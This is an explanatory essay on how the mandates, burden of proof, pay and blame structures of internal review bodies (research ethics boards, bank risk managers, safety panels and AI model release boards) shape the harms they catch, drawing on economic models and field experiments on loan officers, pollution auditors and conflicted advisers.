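# How the mandate and incentives of internal review bodies shape what risks they catch

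## What internal review bodies do and what a mandate contains

An internal review body is a group inside an organisation, or hired by it, that must assess a proposal before the organisation acts on it. Universities have such groups for experiments on people, banks for loans and space agencies for launches. In the last few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models have set them up for model releases. In each case, people other than the proposers review a plan that will probably go well but might go badly. How much the reviewers catch depends partly on their skill, but also on their mandate and incentives. Their mandate is what they have to decide, on which cases, by what standard and with what power. Their incentives are what they stand to gain or lose by saying yes or no.

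### Four kinds of review body

Research ethics boards, which American law calls institutional review boards (IRBs), review studies on human subjects. Congress made them compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, in which the US Public Health Service had recorded the course of syphilis in African American men without offering them penicillin. About 1,800 organisations run some 2,300 of these boards in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A researcher submits a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, and the board approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. Federal rules, set out in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), require at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Universities generally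 fund their own boards. Independent boards belong to no research institution and earn their income from reviews. The share of investigational drug research they review rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

In a bank, a loan officer puts forward the application and a credit committee or risk manager signs it off. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) describes how this worked for mortgages at a large European bank. The loan officer entered the applicant's details into a system that produced a rating. Officers could grant the safer-looking loans alone. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, also paid by the bank, in another office. The risk manager never spoke to the borrower and made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

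Engineering safety review panels examine a design or an operation, such as a rocket launch or the restart of a plant, before it goes ahead. The project's engineers and contractors submit test results and an analysis of what could go wrong. The panel questions them, and then a programme manager often decides whether to proceed. The organisation whose schedule the panel can delay usually also funds the panel.

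An AI release board assesses whether a company should put a new model into use. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, staff write reports on what a model can do and on its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reads those reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in-house experts draft a risk report. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Both companies pay for the review of their own products. The arrangements are still changing. In *OpenAI is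 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had concluded its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate can be divided into six parts: the question the body must answer, what it reviews, who bears the burden of proof, what happens if nobody decides, what power the body has, and who, if anyone, can override it. Two bodies with the same name can differ on all of these.

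A mandate sets the question a review body must answer, such as whether a project is safe, whether it is worth the risk, or whether the team followed the procedure. An IRB must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. But under the eCFR, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore fulfil its mandate and still approve a study whose results cause harm ten years later.

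A review body's scope determines which cases reach it, so even careful reviewers can't catch harms that fall outside that scope. At the bank in Berg's study, only 11% of applications needed a risk manager. OpenAI's advisory group works with a list of tracked dangers (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), while the company handles political persuasion under other policies.

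The burden of proof is the duty to show that a proposal is safe, or that it is unsafe, in order to get the decision one wants. A proposer who bears this burden can meet it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

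A mandate also determines what happens if the reviewers reach no decision, because they disagree or have not finished. A study cannot begin while an IRB is undecided, but OpenAI's leadership can go ahead with a model without waiting for its advisory group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

A review body may have a veto, which lets it stop a proposal alone, or it may only advise whoever decides. IRBs have a veto, since university officials may block a study that the board approved but may not approve one that it did not. Within a single body, the power to approve can also be separate from the power to refuse. Under the eCFR rules, one experienced IRB member may review certain low-risk studies alone and approve them, but only a full meeting may disapprove them.

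Finally, a mandate specifies who may override the result. OpenAI's board of directors may reverse a decision by the company's leadership, and the company's safety committee, together with the full board, may delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide first and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in governing the company). But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

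### Incentives

A mandate describes what reviewers are supposed to do. Whether they do it depends a good deal on pay, appointment, career, workload and blame.

Pay is the easiest incentive to see. At the bank Berg studied, loan officers earned more when they made more loans, while risk managers drew a fixed salary. According to GAO, some policymakers worry that independent IRBs may put volume ahead of protecting subjects because they earn more by reviewing more studies. Anthropic has a rule against a similar problem. Its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success, and they may not hold any financial interest in Anthropic.

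Appointments influence reviewers less visibly. OpenAI's leadership picks the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so the people who receive the advice also choose the advisers. Reviewers can face career pressure even without a written rule, because a reviewer who delays a project may be working for its manager two years later.

Workload cuts into the time each file gets, and it can also tilt the decision when one answer takes more effort than the other. An IRB that disapproves a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, and it owes the researcher no such explanation for an approval. (It does have to satisfy itself on every criterion before approving, so the extra work is not all on one side.)

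Blame may matter as much as pay. When too many loans went bad at the bank Berg studied, people there blamed risk management rather than the loan officers. A risk manager on a fixed salary gains nothing by approving a good loan but can lose reputation over a bad one, and so has a strong incentive to refuse. The bank seems to have known this, since it held risk managers to an implicit commitment to accept a certain fraction of applications, and they accepted about 80%.

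Berg likens these risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. Here, the term means a reviewer assigned to argue against approval. The bank's risk managers had a slightly broader role, because they also made the decision.

### One loan application under two mandates

Under a pro-approval mandate, the organisation expects the body to help proposals go ahead, and the body must justify stopping them. If the body has a gatekeeping mandate instead, no proposal can go ahead until the body judges it safe enough.

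One application Berg describes shows the difference. The applicants want to buy an old house that clearly needs refurbishment. Their file doesn't include the cost of the work or any sign that they could do it themselves, and their income would not cover extra expenses.

Suppose the reviewer has a pro-approval mandate. To stop the loan, she has to show that it is likely to fail, and for that she needs a repair estimate, which nobody has made. She can ask for one, but the loan officer is waiting, the rating is within the permitted range, and a bad feeling about the roof is a weak justification. She may well approve the loan with a condition or two.

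If the risk manager has a gatekeeping mandate instead, the applicants have to supply the missing estimate. She can hold the loan until they come back with a builder's quote and a way to pay it, without having to prove that the repairs will ruin them. The real risk manager rejected the application. Her guess about the risk is the same under both mandates, but the mandate changes who loses when a number is missing.

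With a complete file, the two mandates would often lead to the same decision. Under either one, a reviewer would reject the loan if a surveyor reported a collapsing roof, and approve it if the repair quote was modest and the applicant had savings to cover it. The mandates lead to different decisions when the evidence is thin, so the choice between them should matter most for proposals without much of a track record.

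Real mandates tend to be mixed. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a release once it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is gatekeeping language. But under the same document, the group also strives for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours less intervention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a rule that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it takes further measures to reduce that risk. This rule constrains the company but does not give the advisory group the power to decide whether a model is released.

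### Two kinds of error, and why one of them is hard to count

A review body can err by approving a harmful proposal (a missed harm) or by blocking a harmless one (a false rejection). The rejection rate is the share of submissions that the body turns down, and people often quote it as a measure of strictness because it is the easiest figure to get.

A board's rejection rate alone reveals little about how well it catches harmful proposals. If a board reviews 100 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and rejects 15, including 6 of the harmful ones, it misses 4 harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 9 harmless ones. A board that rejected 15 proposals at random would have the same 15% rejection rate but would miss an average of 8.5 of the 10 harmful ones.

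The two boards differ in detection ability, which is how well a body tells harmful proposals from harmless ones, whatever its approval threshold. The threshold is the level of apparent risk above which the body rejects a proposal. If the body lowers its threshold, it misses fewer harmful proposals but rejects more harmless ones. Better detection can reduce both kinds of error at once. A change of mandate might lower the threshold by making reviewers warier, or it might improve detection by making them read more carefully, and a rejection rate cannot show which of these happened.

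Counting the harms that a review body missed is very hard outside a few fields. It is easier in lending, where Berg could check whether each loan defaulted within 24 months, and the bank kept all its mortgages on its own books. Even there, nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

In other cases, the harm may emerge late. Penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the men in the Tuskegee study went without it until a press report in 1972. People may also fail to trace harm back to a trial's approval, because patients who do badly in a trial were often ill to begin with. GAO found that the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. Such an assessment is difficult partly because no validated measures exist, and partly because the boards are only one of several safeguards, so it is unclear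 which one is responsible for a good or bad outcome.

The harm may also be rare. The risks in OpenAI's governance framework include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Suppose a review body clears 30 models and no such disaster follows. If the risk is the same for each model and the cases are independent, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) shows that this record is compatible with a risk of roughly 10% per model. A clean record over a few dozen decisions is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are good at spotting catastrophic risks.

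### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have found several partial ways around this problem. They can use economic theory to work out how a reviewer with given incentives would behave, which helps explain why a mandate might matter but not how much. In controlled experiments, they randomly assign reviewers to different pay or roles. Because they already know which proposals are bad, they can count both the bad proposals approved and the good ones rejected, though the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. In natural experiments, they study a rule change in a real organisation, such as a bank that starts sending more loans to risk managers. These studies can show cause and effect at realistic stakes, but mostly in fields where outcomes are recorded.

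A test submission is a proposal with a known flaw, or a duplicate of one already reviewed, that someone sends in to see what the body does. GAO once sent independent IRBs a proposal for a medical device that did not exist. This method shows directly when a body misses a harm, but usually in very few cases. Ordinary records cover far more decisions, but they mainly show rejection rates and requests for changes. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how reviewers came to approve something that failed. But investigators rarely write up launches that went fine, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. For AI companies, the main evidence is the policies and decisions they have chosen to publish. The policies show what powers a review body has on paper, and the decisions show some of how it has used them.

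## What theory predicts about reviewers and their mandates

### The cut-off between approving and rejecting

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject a proposal, and she thinks it will do harm with probability p. If it does harm, the loss is L. If it does not, the benefit is B. Rejection leaves everyone where they were. Approval is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, so she should reject when that figure is negative, which happens when

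p > B/(B + L)

If the loss would be as large as the benefit, the cut-off is a 50% chance of harm, and the reviewer should approve anything more likely to go well than badly. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the cut-off falls to 1%, and she should reject even a proposal with a 98% chance of going well. A body with the lower cut-off will therefore rightly block many proposals that would have been harmless.

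A reviewer who learns nothing from a file has to rely on how often such proposals go wrong. If 5% of them do, she approves when the cut-off for rejection is a 50% risk and rejects when it is a 1% risk. A pro-approval mandate amounts to a high cut-off and a gatekeeping mandate to a low one, so gatekeeping suits cases where the possible loss is much larger than the benefit.

The rule leaves out some of reviewers' options, such as attaching conditions, asking for another test or allowing a small trial first, which are often better than approving or rejecting a proposal outright. It also weighs one person's loss against another's gain, which is awkward in a medical trial, where the subjects carry the risk and future patients get much of the benefit.

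### Why the rejection rate does not measure detection

A reviewer has to estimate p, and her estimate is sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 submissions arrive, 5 of them harmful, and the body gives each one a risk score. Scores for the harmless submissions follow a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the harmful ones follow a curve of the same width centered on 2, so the two groups overlap. The body rejects every submission that scores above its threshold.

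| Quality of review | Rejects scores above | Total rejections | Harmless proposals rejected | Harmful proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | about 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Careful | 1 | about 19 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Hurried | 1 | about 18 | 15 | 2.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the missed harms by about two thirds but adds 13 false rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on L and B. A submission that scores exactly 1 has a 5% chance of being harmful, so a threshold of 1 is right if the loss L is 19 times the benefit B. If L is 99 times B, the threshold should drop to about 0.17. The body would then reject 46 of the 100 submissions, 41 of them harmless, and would miss about one harmful proposal in every six batches of this size.

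In the last row, the reviewers have less time per file and spot fewer of the warning signs, so harmful proposals score 1 on average instead of 2. With the threshold unchanged, rejections fall only from 19 to 18, but missed harms triple. A manager who watched only the rejection rate would not notice the change. The hurried body rejects nearly four times as many proposals as the careful body with the threshold of 2 and misses just as many harmful ones. To get back to 0.8 missed harms without more time, it would have to reject every proposal that scores above 0, or about 52 in 100.

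The bell curves are the weak point here because they imply that a harmful proposal usually looks at least somewhat risky. If a new kind of harm leaves no trace in the evidence reviewers look at, a proposal that would cause it gets the same scores as a harmless one, and a stricter threshold catches it only by luck.

### Several reviewers in a row

An organisation that worries about missed harms may add more reviewers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, a project rejected by one reviewer can go to another, and one acceptance is enough. If each of two reviewers accepts a project with probability q, it passes the hierarchy with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which is larger. The results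 differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between the two depends on whether the projects they disagree on are, on average, worth doing. When bad projects lose far more than good ones gain, they probably aren't, and the hierarchy is the better choice.

A proposal might need approval from three reviewers, who each catch 50% of harmful proposals and wrongly reject 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmful proposal with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. They also wrongly reject about 27% of harmless proposals, because the probability that all three approve one is 0.9³, or about 73%.

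Part of that improvement comes from strictness alone. If scores follow a bell curve, one reviewer of the same skill who lowered her threshold for rejection until she also rejected 27% of harmless proposals would catch about 75% of the harmful ones. The remaining gain, from 75% to 87.5%, comes from having three independent reviews. It disappears if the three reviewers have identical evidence and judgment, because they then always agree, and together they catch 50% and wrongly reject 10%, just as one of them would. Three people who all read the same summary from the project team may perform much more like one reviewer than like three independent ones.

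The voting rule also affects which errors reviewers make. If the same three independent reviewers reject by majority, they still catch 50% of harmful proposals, but they wrongly reject fewer than 3% of harmless ones. An organisation can therefore use extra reviewers either to miss fewer harmful proposals or to reject fewer harmless ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each extra evaluation adds cost.

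So far each reviewer has behaved as if she were alone, but Sah and Stiglitz found that she shouldn't. Reviewers in a hierarchy should set looser standards than those in a polyarchy, because the first reviewer knows that someone will check the project again and the second knows that someone already has. Looser standards need not be a problem. If each of the three reviewers relaxes her standard until she catches only 30% of harmful proposals, she wrongly rejects about 3.5% of harmless ones. Together they still catch 66% of harmful proposals and wrongly reject about 10% of harmless ones, which is better than one reviewer working alone.

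The result is worse if they relax by reading less carefully. Three reviewers who each catch only 20% of harmful proposals, and still wrongly reject 10% of harmless ones, together catch 49%. One careful reviewer would catch slightly more harmful proposals and block far fewer harmless ones. Sah and Stiglitz leave this possibility out of their model of a hierarchy, in which everybody wants the organisation to do well and nobody shirks.

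They also show that requiring every reviewer's approval is equivalent to giving every reviewer a veto, provided that coordination takes no time or effort. Real offices don't meet that condition. When a reviewer is on holiday, a project that needs her approval waits, while one she can only veto goes ahead.

### Why an organisation might pay people to take sides

Reviewers with the same job and incentives may all stop looking at the same point. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offered an explanation of why organisations so often give people opposed jobs instead, as courts do with prosecutors and defence lawyers. Their argument concerns who will make the effort to look for inconvenient evidence.

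Suppose a hospital runs a small programme with a new treatment and must decide whether to expand the programme, stop it or leave it alone. It will expand the programme if it has evidence that the treatment works, and stop it if it has evidence that the treatment harms people. If it has neither kind of evidence, or both, it will leave the programme alone. The hospital can't easily write a contract that pays for good evidence, because evidence is hard to describe in advance and to verify afterwards. But it can tie pay to the decision, which everyone can see.

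Suppose one investigator could search for evidence on either side. Each search takes a week and succeeds half the time, and the hospital promises her a bonus if it changes course. If she makes one search, she has a 50% chance of the bonus. If she makes both, her chance is still 50%, because two findings cancel out and she earns the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds. The second week of work therefore adds nothing to her expected pay. If she has already found something, the other search can only lose her the bonus. Paying her when the hospital leaves the programme alone doesn't help either, because she can collect that money without searching.

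Now suppose the hospital hires two people and pays one if it expands the programme and the other if it stops the programme. Each is paid when her own search succeeds and her rival's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. A payment of four weeks' wages is just enough to make each of them search, and the hospital pays two weeks' wages on average for two weeks of work. Although neither person is neutral, the hospital gets evidence on both sides.

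*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) examines what happens when the search takes time. If the advocate for expansion finds good evidence early, her rival can no longer get the programme stopped. The rival can at most bring the decision back to no change, so the hospital has to reward that outcome too, and it will sometimes pay people who did nothing to earn it. Having the advocates work in turn reduces this waste, because the hospital can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first one found, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. Beniers and colleagues point to government budgets, where spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. If the choice is yes or no and the default is no, working in turn also avoids unnecessary search, because nobody needs to look for objections until the proposer has made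 a case. This is a practical argument for a gatekeeping mandate that puts the burden of proof on the proposer.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, gives another reason to do so. He compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties, assuming that the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Hearing opposed parties still leads to better decisions, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where it draws out the most information. In the loan application with the missing repair estimate, the buyers can get a builder's quote far more easily than the bank can. If they have to produce one and don't, the bank has reason to suspect that the repairs would be expensive.

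Berg uses the advocates model to explain why the bank he studied set loan officers and risk managers against each other. But in the model a third person hears both sides and decides, whereas the bank's risk managers made the decision themselves. A reviewer with a veto can reject a proposal without finding the evidence an advocate would need to persuade someone else.

The model also assumes that advocates can't forge or conceal evidence. That is a large assumption inside a company, where a project team may run the tests, choose which to report and gain from approval. The model further assumes that pay is enough to make someone search hard for evidence supporting a side she may not believe in. Experiments on assigned dissent can test this second assumption. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, suggests avoiding the problem by hiring people who already lean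 one way, since they cost less to motivate than impartial people.

### Formal and real authority

A review body may have a formal veto but almost never be in a position to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes the project he prefers, and she approves it because a better-informed person with roughly similar aims will probably choose better.

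Suppose the superior learns enough to judge 20% of decisions and the subordinate learns enough to judge 90%. Her preference settles the 20%, and his settles 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), although she could legally overrule him every time. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time a superior should spend checking it, and that if she trusts the subordinate enough she should not check at all. They also find that firms do best when superiors have somewhat too much to do, because staff put more effort into new projects when they expect less interference, and an overloaded superior can't interfere much. A review body with too many files, or with a launch date three days away, is in a similar position to that superior. The result suggests that an organisation may have a commercial reason to keep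 its review body short of time, whether or not anyone plans it.

Formal authority can also reduce what a reviewer learns. Before anyone investigates, the subordinate may know something that would make the superior's inquiry easier. He shares it if he expects to like what she would choose. If their aims are too far apart, he keeps quiet, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. When he has the final say, she can't overrule him, and in the basic version of the model he always gains by helping her learn more. So a body that can only advise may hear things that a body with a veto does not. This doesn't make advice better than a veto, since whoever receives the advice can ignore it, but a veto works best when the project team also has a separate duty to disclose what it knows.

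The model assumes that even the subordinate's favourite project is normally harmless to the superior, which is why rubber-stamping makes sense there. This assumption fits safety review badly. If a project might cause a loss 99 times its benefit, an uninformed reviewer should refuse it unless the chance of harm is below 1%. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the possible projects would be harmful. The superior can then use her formal authority to demand evidence that rules that project out, and rubber-stamp only after she gets it. She needs to know much less than if she investigated everything herself, but she must be able to check the evidence. A safety case does a similar job, and the reviewer must likewise be able to check the evidence in it.

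### What reviewers get blamed for

Reviewers in these models mostly care about the organisation's losses or respond to designed rewards. A real reviewer may care more about trouble for herself. Suppose c is the burden on her of the complaints and awkward meetings that follow each rejection, and m is the burden of the blame she expects for each harm she misses. She then does best by rejecting whenever p exceeds c/m. This cut-off doesn't depend on B or L, so it matches the right one only by chance or if her incentives are designed to make it match.

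A reviewer becomes too strict when people notice the harms she misses but not the good proposals she turns down. Her c is then close to zero, and so is her cut-off. An acceptance quota like the one that restrained Berg's risk managers also rewards detection ability, because once the number of rejections is more or less fixed, a risk manager can reduce her blame only by picking out the worst loans. But in a year with unusually many bad applications, the quota will force her to accept some of them.

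A reviewer becomes too lax when complaints arrive at once and harms surface late or never. Suppose a missed harm would hurt her 100 times as much as a complaint, but people trace only one harm in 20 back to the review. Her expected penalty for a missed harm (m) is then five times her penalty for a complaint (c), so her private cut-off is a 20% chance of harm. If the loss from a harm is 99 times the proposal's benefit, the cut-off should be 1%. She will therefore approve a proposal with a 10% chance of harm, although its expected loss is eleven times its expected benefit.

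Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, analysed officials whose superiors supervise them largely through complaints. Applicants complain when an official wrongly refuses them but not when they get something they shouldn't, so officials are tempted to give in. Organisations can respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints, delaying decisions or biasing oversight against applicants. Prendergast shows that these responses can be efficient, even though they look like bad management from outside. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that feedback from the people an agent serves improves decisions when they want what the organisation wants, and can make decisions worse when they don't. Satisfaction scores from project teams are the harmful kind of feedback for a review body, unless it also hears from the people who would bear the risk.

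This model leaves out conscience and professional pride. Many reviewers will stop a dangerous project whatever the consequences for themselves. The model is more useful for doubtful cases, where a reviewer can sincerely convince herself of either answer.

### Deterrence

A review body can also prevent harm without rejecting anything, because people who expect a rejection may not apply. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models when this happens in drug approval. A company knows whether its drug is good, and it must pay for a clinical trial before the regulator will consider it. Say the trial costs C, approval is worth V to the company, and a bad drug passes by luck with probability α. A company with a bad drug expects to gain αV − C, so it won't apply if α is less than C/V. Tetenov estimates this ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large, expensive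 trial that usually comes last before approval. A regulator can therefore accept a fairly high chance of approving any one bad drug it reviews and still discourage companies from submitting bad drugs.

In the example of the 100 submissions, deterrence can make an effective review body look useless. Assume that the proposers of the 5 harmful submissions know they are harmful, and that preparing a submission takes effort worth a fifth of the value of approval, so they submit only if the chance of approval is above 20%. Under careful review with a threshold of 1, a harmful proposal has a 16% chance of approval, so they submit none. The body receives 95 harmless proposals and rejects about 15 of them. Its record shows no harmful proposals caught and 15 harmless ones blocked, and an auditor could easily conclude that it only obstructs. If the organisation then cuts the reviewers' time, the chance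 of approval for a harmful proposal rises to 50%, all five are submitted, and the body approves 2.5 of them on average.

Aghion and Tirole also warn that any measure of a superior's authority based on how often she overrules subordinates has to allow for self-censorship, because subordinates drop ideas they know she won't accept. A low rejection rate could mean that a review body approves everything without scrutiny, or that people don't send it proposals they expect it to reject.

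Deterrence depends on proposers paying for each attempt. If each claim has a 15% chance of passing by luck, a company that can test five independent claims for the price of one has a 56% chance that at least one passes. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that approval standards should be stricter the less each extra test adds to the cost. Free resubmission to an internal review body would raise the same problem.

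Strict review can also discourage people from submitting good proposals. Sah and Stiglitz note that if a hierarchy's reviewers are no more lenient than a polyarchy's, it accepts fewer projects and so has to offer larger rewards to get the same effort from the people who invent them. Proposals that are never submitted are even harder to count than false rejections, because no file exists for them.

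Deterrence works on people who know or suspect that their proposal is bad. Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, relax Tetenov's assumption somewhat by letting the company hold a private belief about how well its product works. They model how the approval threshold affects whether the company takes part and what it reports. But an engineer who wrongly believes that her design is safe will submit it under any threshold that she expects a safe design to pass. The organisation then depends on reviewers to detect the mistake.

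## Controlled experiments on reviewers' pay, role and workload

Reviewers may look harder for mistakes when they earn more by finding them. Randomised experiments can measure this effect and test whether professional pride cancels it.

### Pay for volume and pay for quality

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, half of them with at least ten years' experience, and had them judge real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the experimenters knew which borrowers had kept up their payments. In each session an officer judged six files: four good loans, one bad loan and one application the lender had refused. The officers did not know these proportions. The experimenters randomly assigned a pay scheme for each session, and the officers made more than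 14,000 decisions in all.

Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for refusing. Under quality pay, she earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan, lost 100 for approving a bad one and got nothing for refusing. Under volume pay, she earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. An officer who cared only about the money would refuse loans with more than a 50% chance of default under the baseline scheme and more than 33% under quality pay, and would approve every loan under volume pay without reading the applications.

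| Pay scheme | All files approved | Good loans refused | Bad loans refused | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 22% | 28% | 64% |
| Quality pay | 69% | 25% | 39% | 64% |
| Volume pay | 84% | 13% | 19% | 65% |

The share of correct decisions barely changed. Most of the files were good, and officers on volume pay judged more of the good loans correctly, which offset their additional mistakes on the others. A bank that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen little difference between the pay schemes.

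Under the baseline scheme, the officers could barely tell good loans from bad ones, refusing bad loans only 6 percentage points more often. Volume pay reduced refusals of both good and bad loans but left the gap at 6 points, which looks like a change in the threshold for refusing a loan. Quality pay widened the gap to 14 points, so it seems to have improved detection of bad loans too.

These are raw averages. After adjusting for the officers' backgrounds, Cole and colleagues estimate that quality pay made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan. When they allowed for differences between individual officers and individual files, the estimate fell to about 6 points and could be due to chance. The effect of volume pay on approvals, a rise of about 8 points, held up in both analyses.

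The officers on quality pay also worked harder. In half of the sessions, officers had to buy most sections of a file out of a small allowance, and they spent an average of 3.2 credits per file under quality pay and 2.0 under the baseline scheme. The extra spending disappeared when the experimenters announced that they would pay three months later. The delay may also have weakened the harmful effect of the volume bonus, since loans approved for a delayed bonus were somewhat more profitable than loans approved for an immediate one. Harms can take years to surface, much longer than three months, so a bonus for correctly predicting a rare danger would probably do little to motivate reviewers.

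The officers also rated each applicant's credit risk. They were not paid for these ratings, and the experimenters told them that the staff never looked at them. When paid by volume, the officers rated applicants about 0.15 standard deviations safer, and Cole and colleagues suggest that they may have convinced themselves the applicants were safer. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference shrinks to 0.006 once the comparison accounts for which officer rated which file.

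Money was clearly not the officers' only motive. On volume pay they still refused 16% of files, even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues attribute this partly to concern for reputation and career. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort also read about 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, while the move from baseline to quality pay raised reading by 23%. An organisation may therefore gain more from choosing diligent reviewers than from changing how it pays its existing ones.

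### Auditors whom the polluter hires

In many reviews, the organisation under review picks and pays the reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied such an arrangement in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical plant in the study would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

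With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

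Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but engineers who checked the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

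Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it under the old arrangement.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of that gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which Duflo and colleagues connect to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for them. This is the kind of deterrence Tetenov modelled, and it seems to have worked where an honest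 report was likely to have consequences.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could take a higher fee without measuring anything. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even if their work was checked. Even if the regulator assigned the auditors, their fee would need to cover the cost of the work.

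The only clue to the parts' separate effects is that reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus started at every plant in the new system at once, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. The experiment is good evidence for combining independent appointment, independent funding and checks, but much weaker evidence for a rule that covers only one of these, such as Anthropic's limit on how far its outside reviewers may depend on it for revenue.

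### Whether a reviewer can set a role aside

The Gujarat auditors who made up readings must have known they were false. A reviewer may also be biased without knowing it, and then a penalty for lying won't help. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested for such unconscious bias in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor in 21%. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But the auditors were probably on their guard, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal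 conviction, and the consent form they signed had the words "independence and bias" in its title.

The second experiment measured what advisers believed separately from what they told their clients. Members of the public worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

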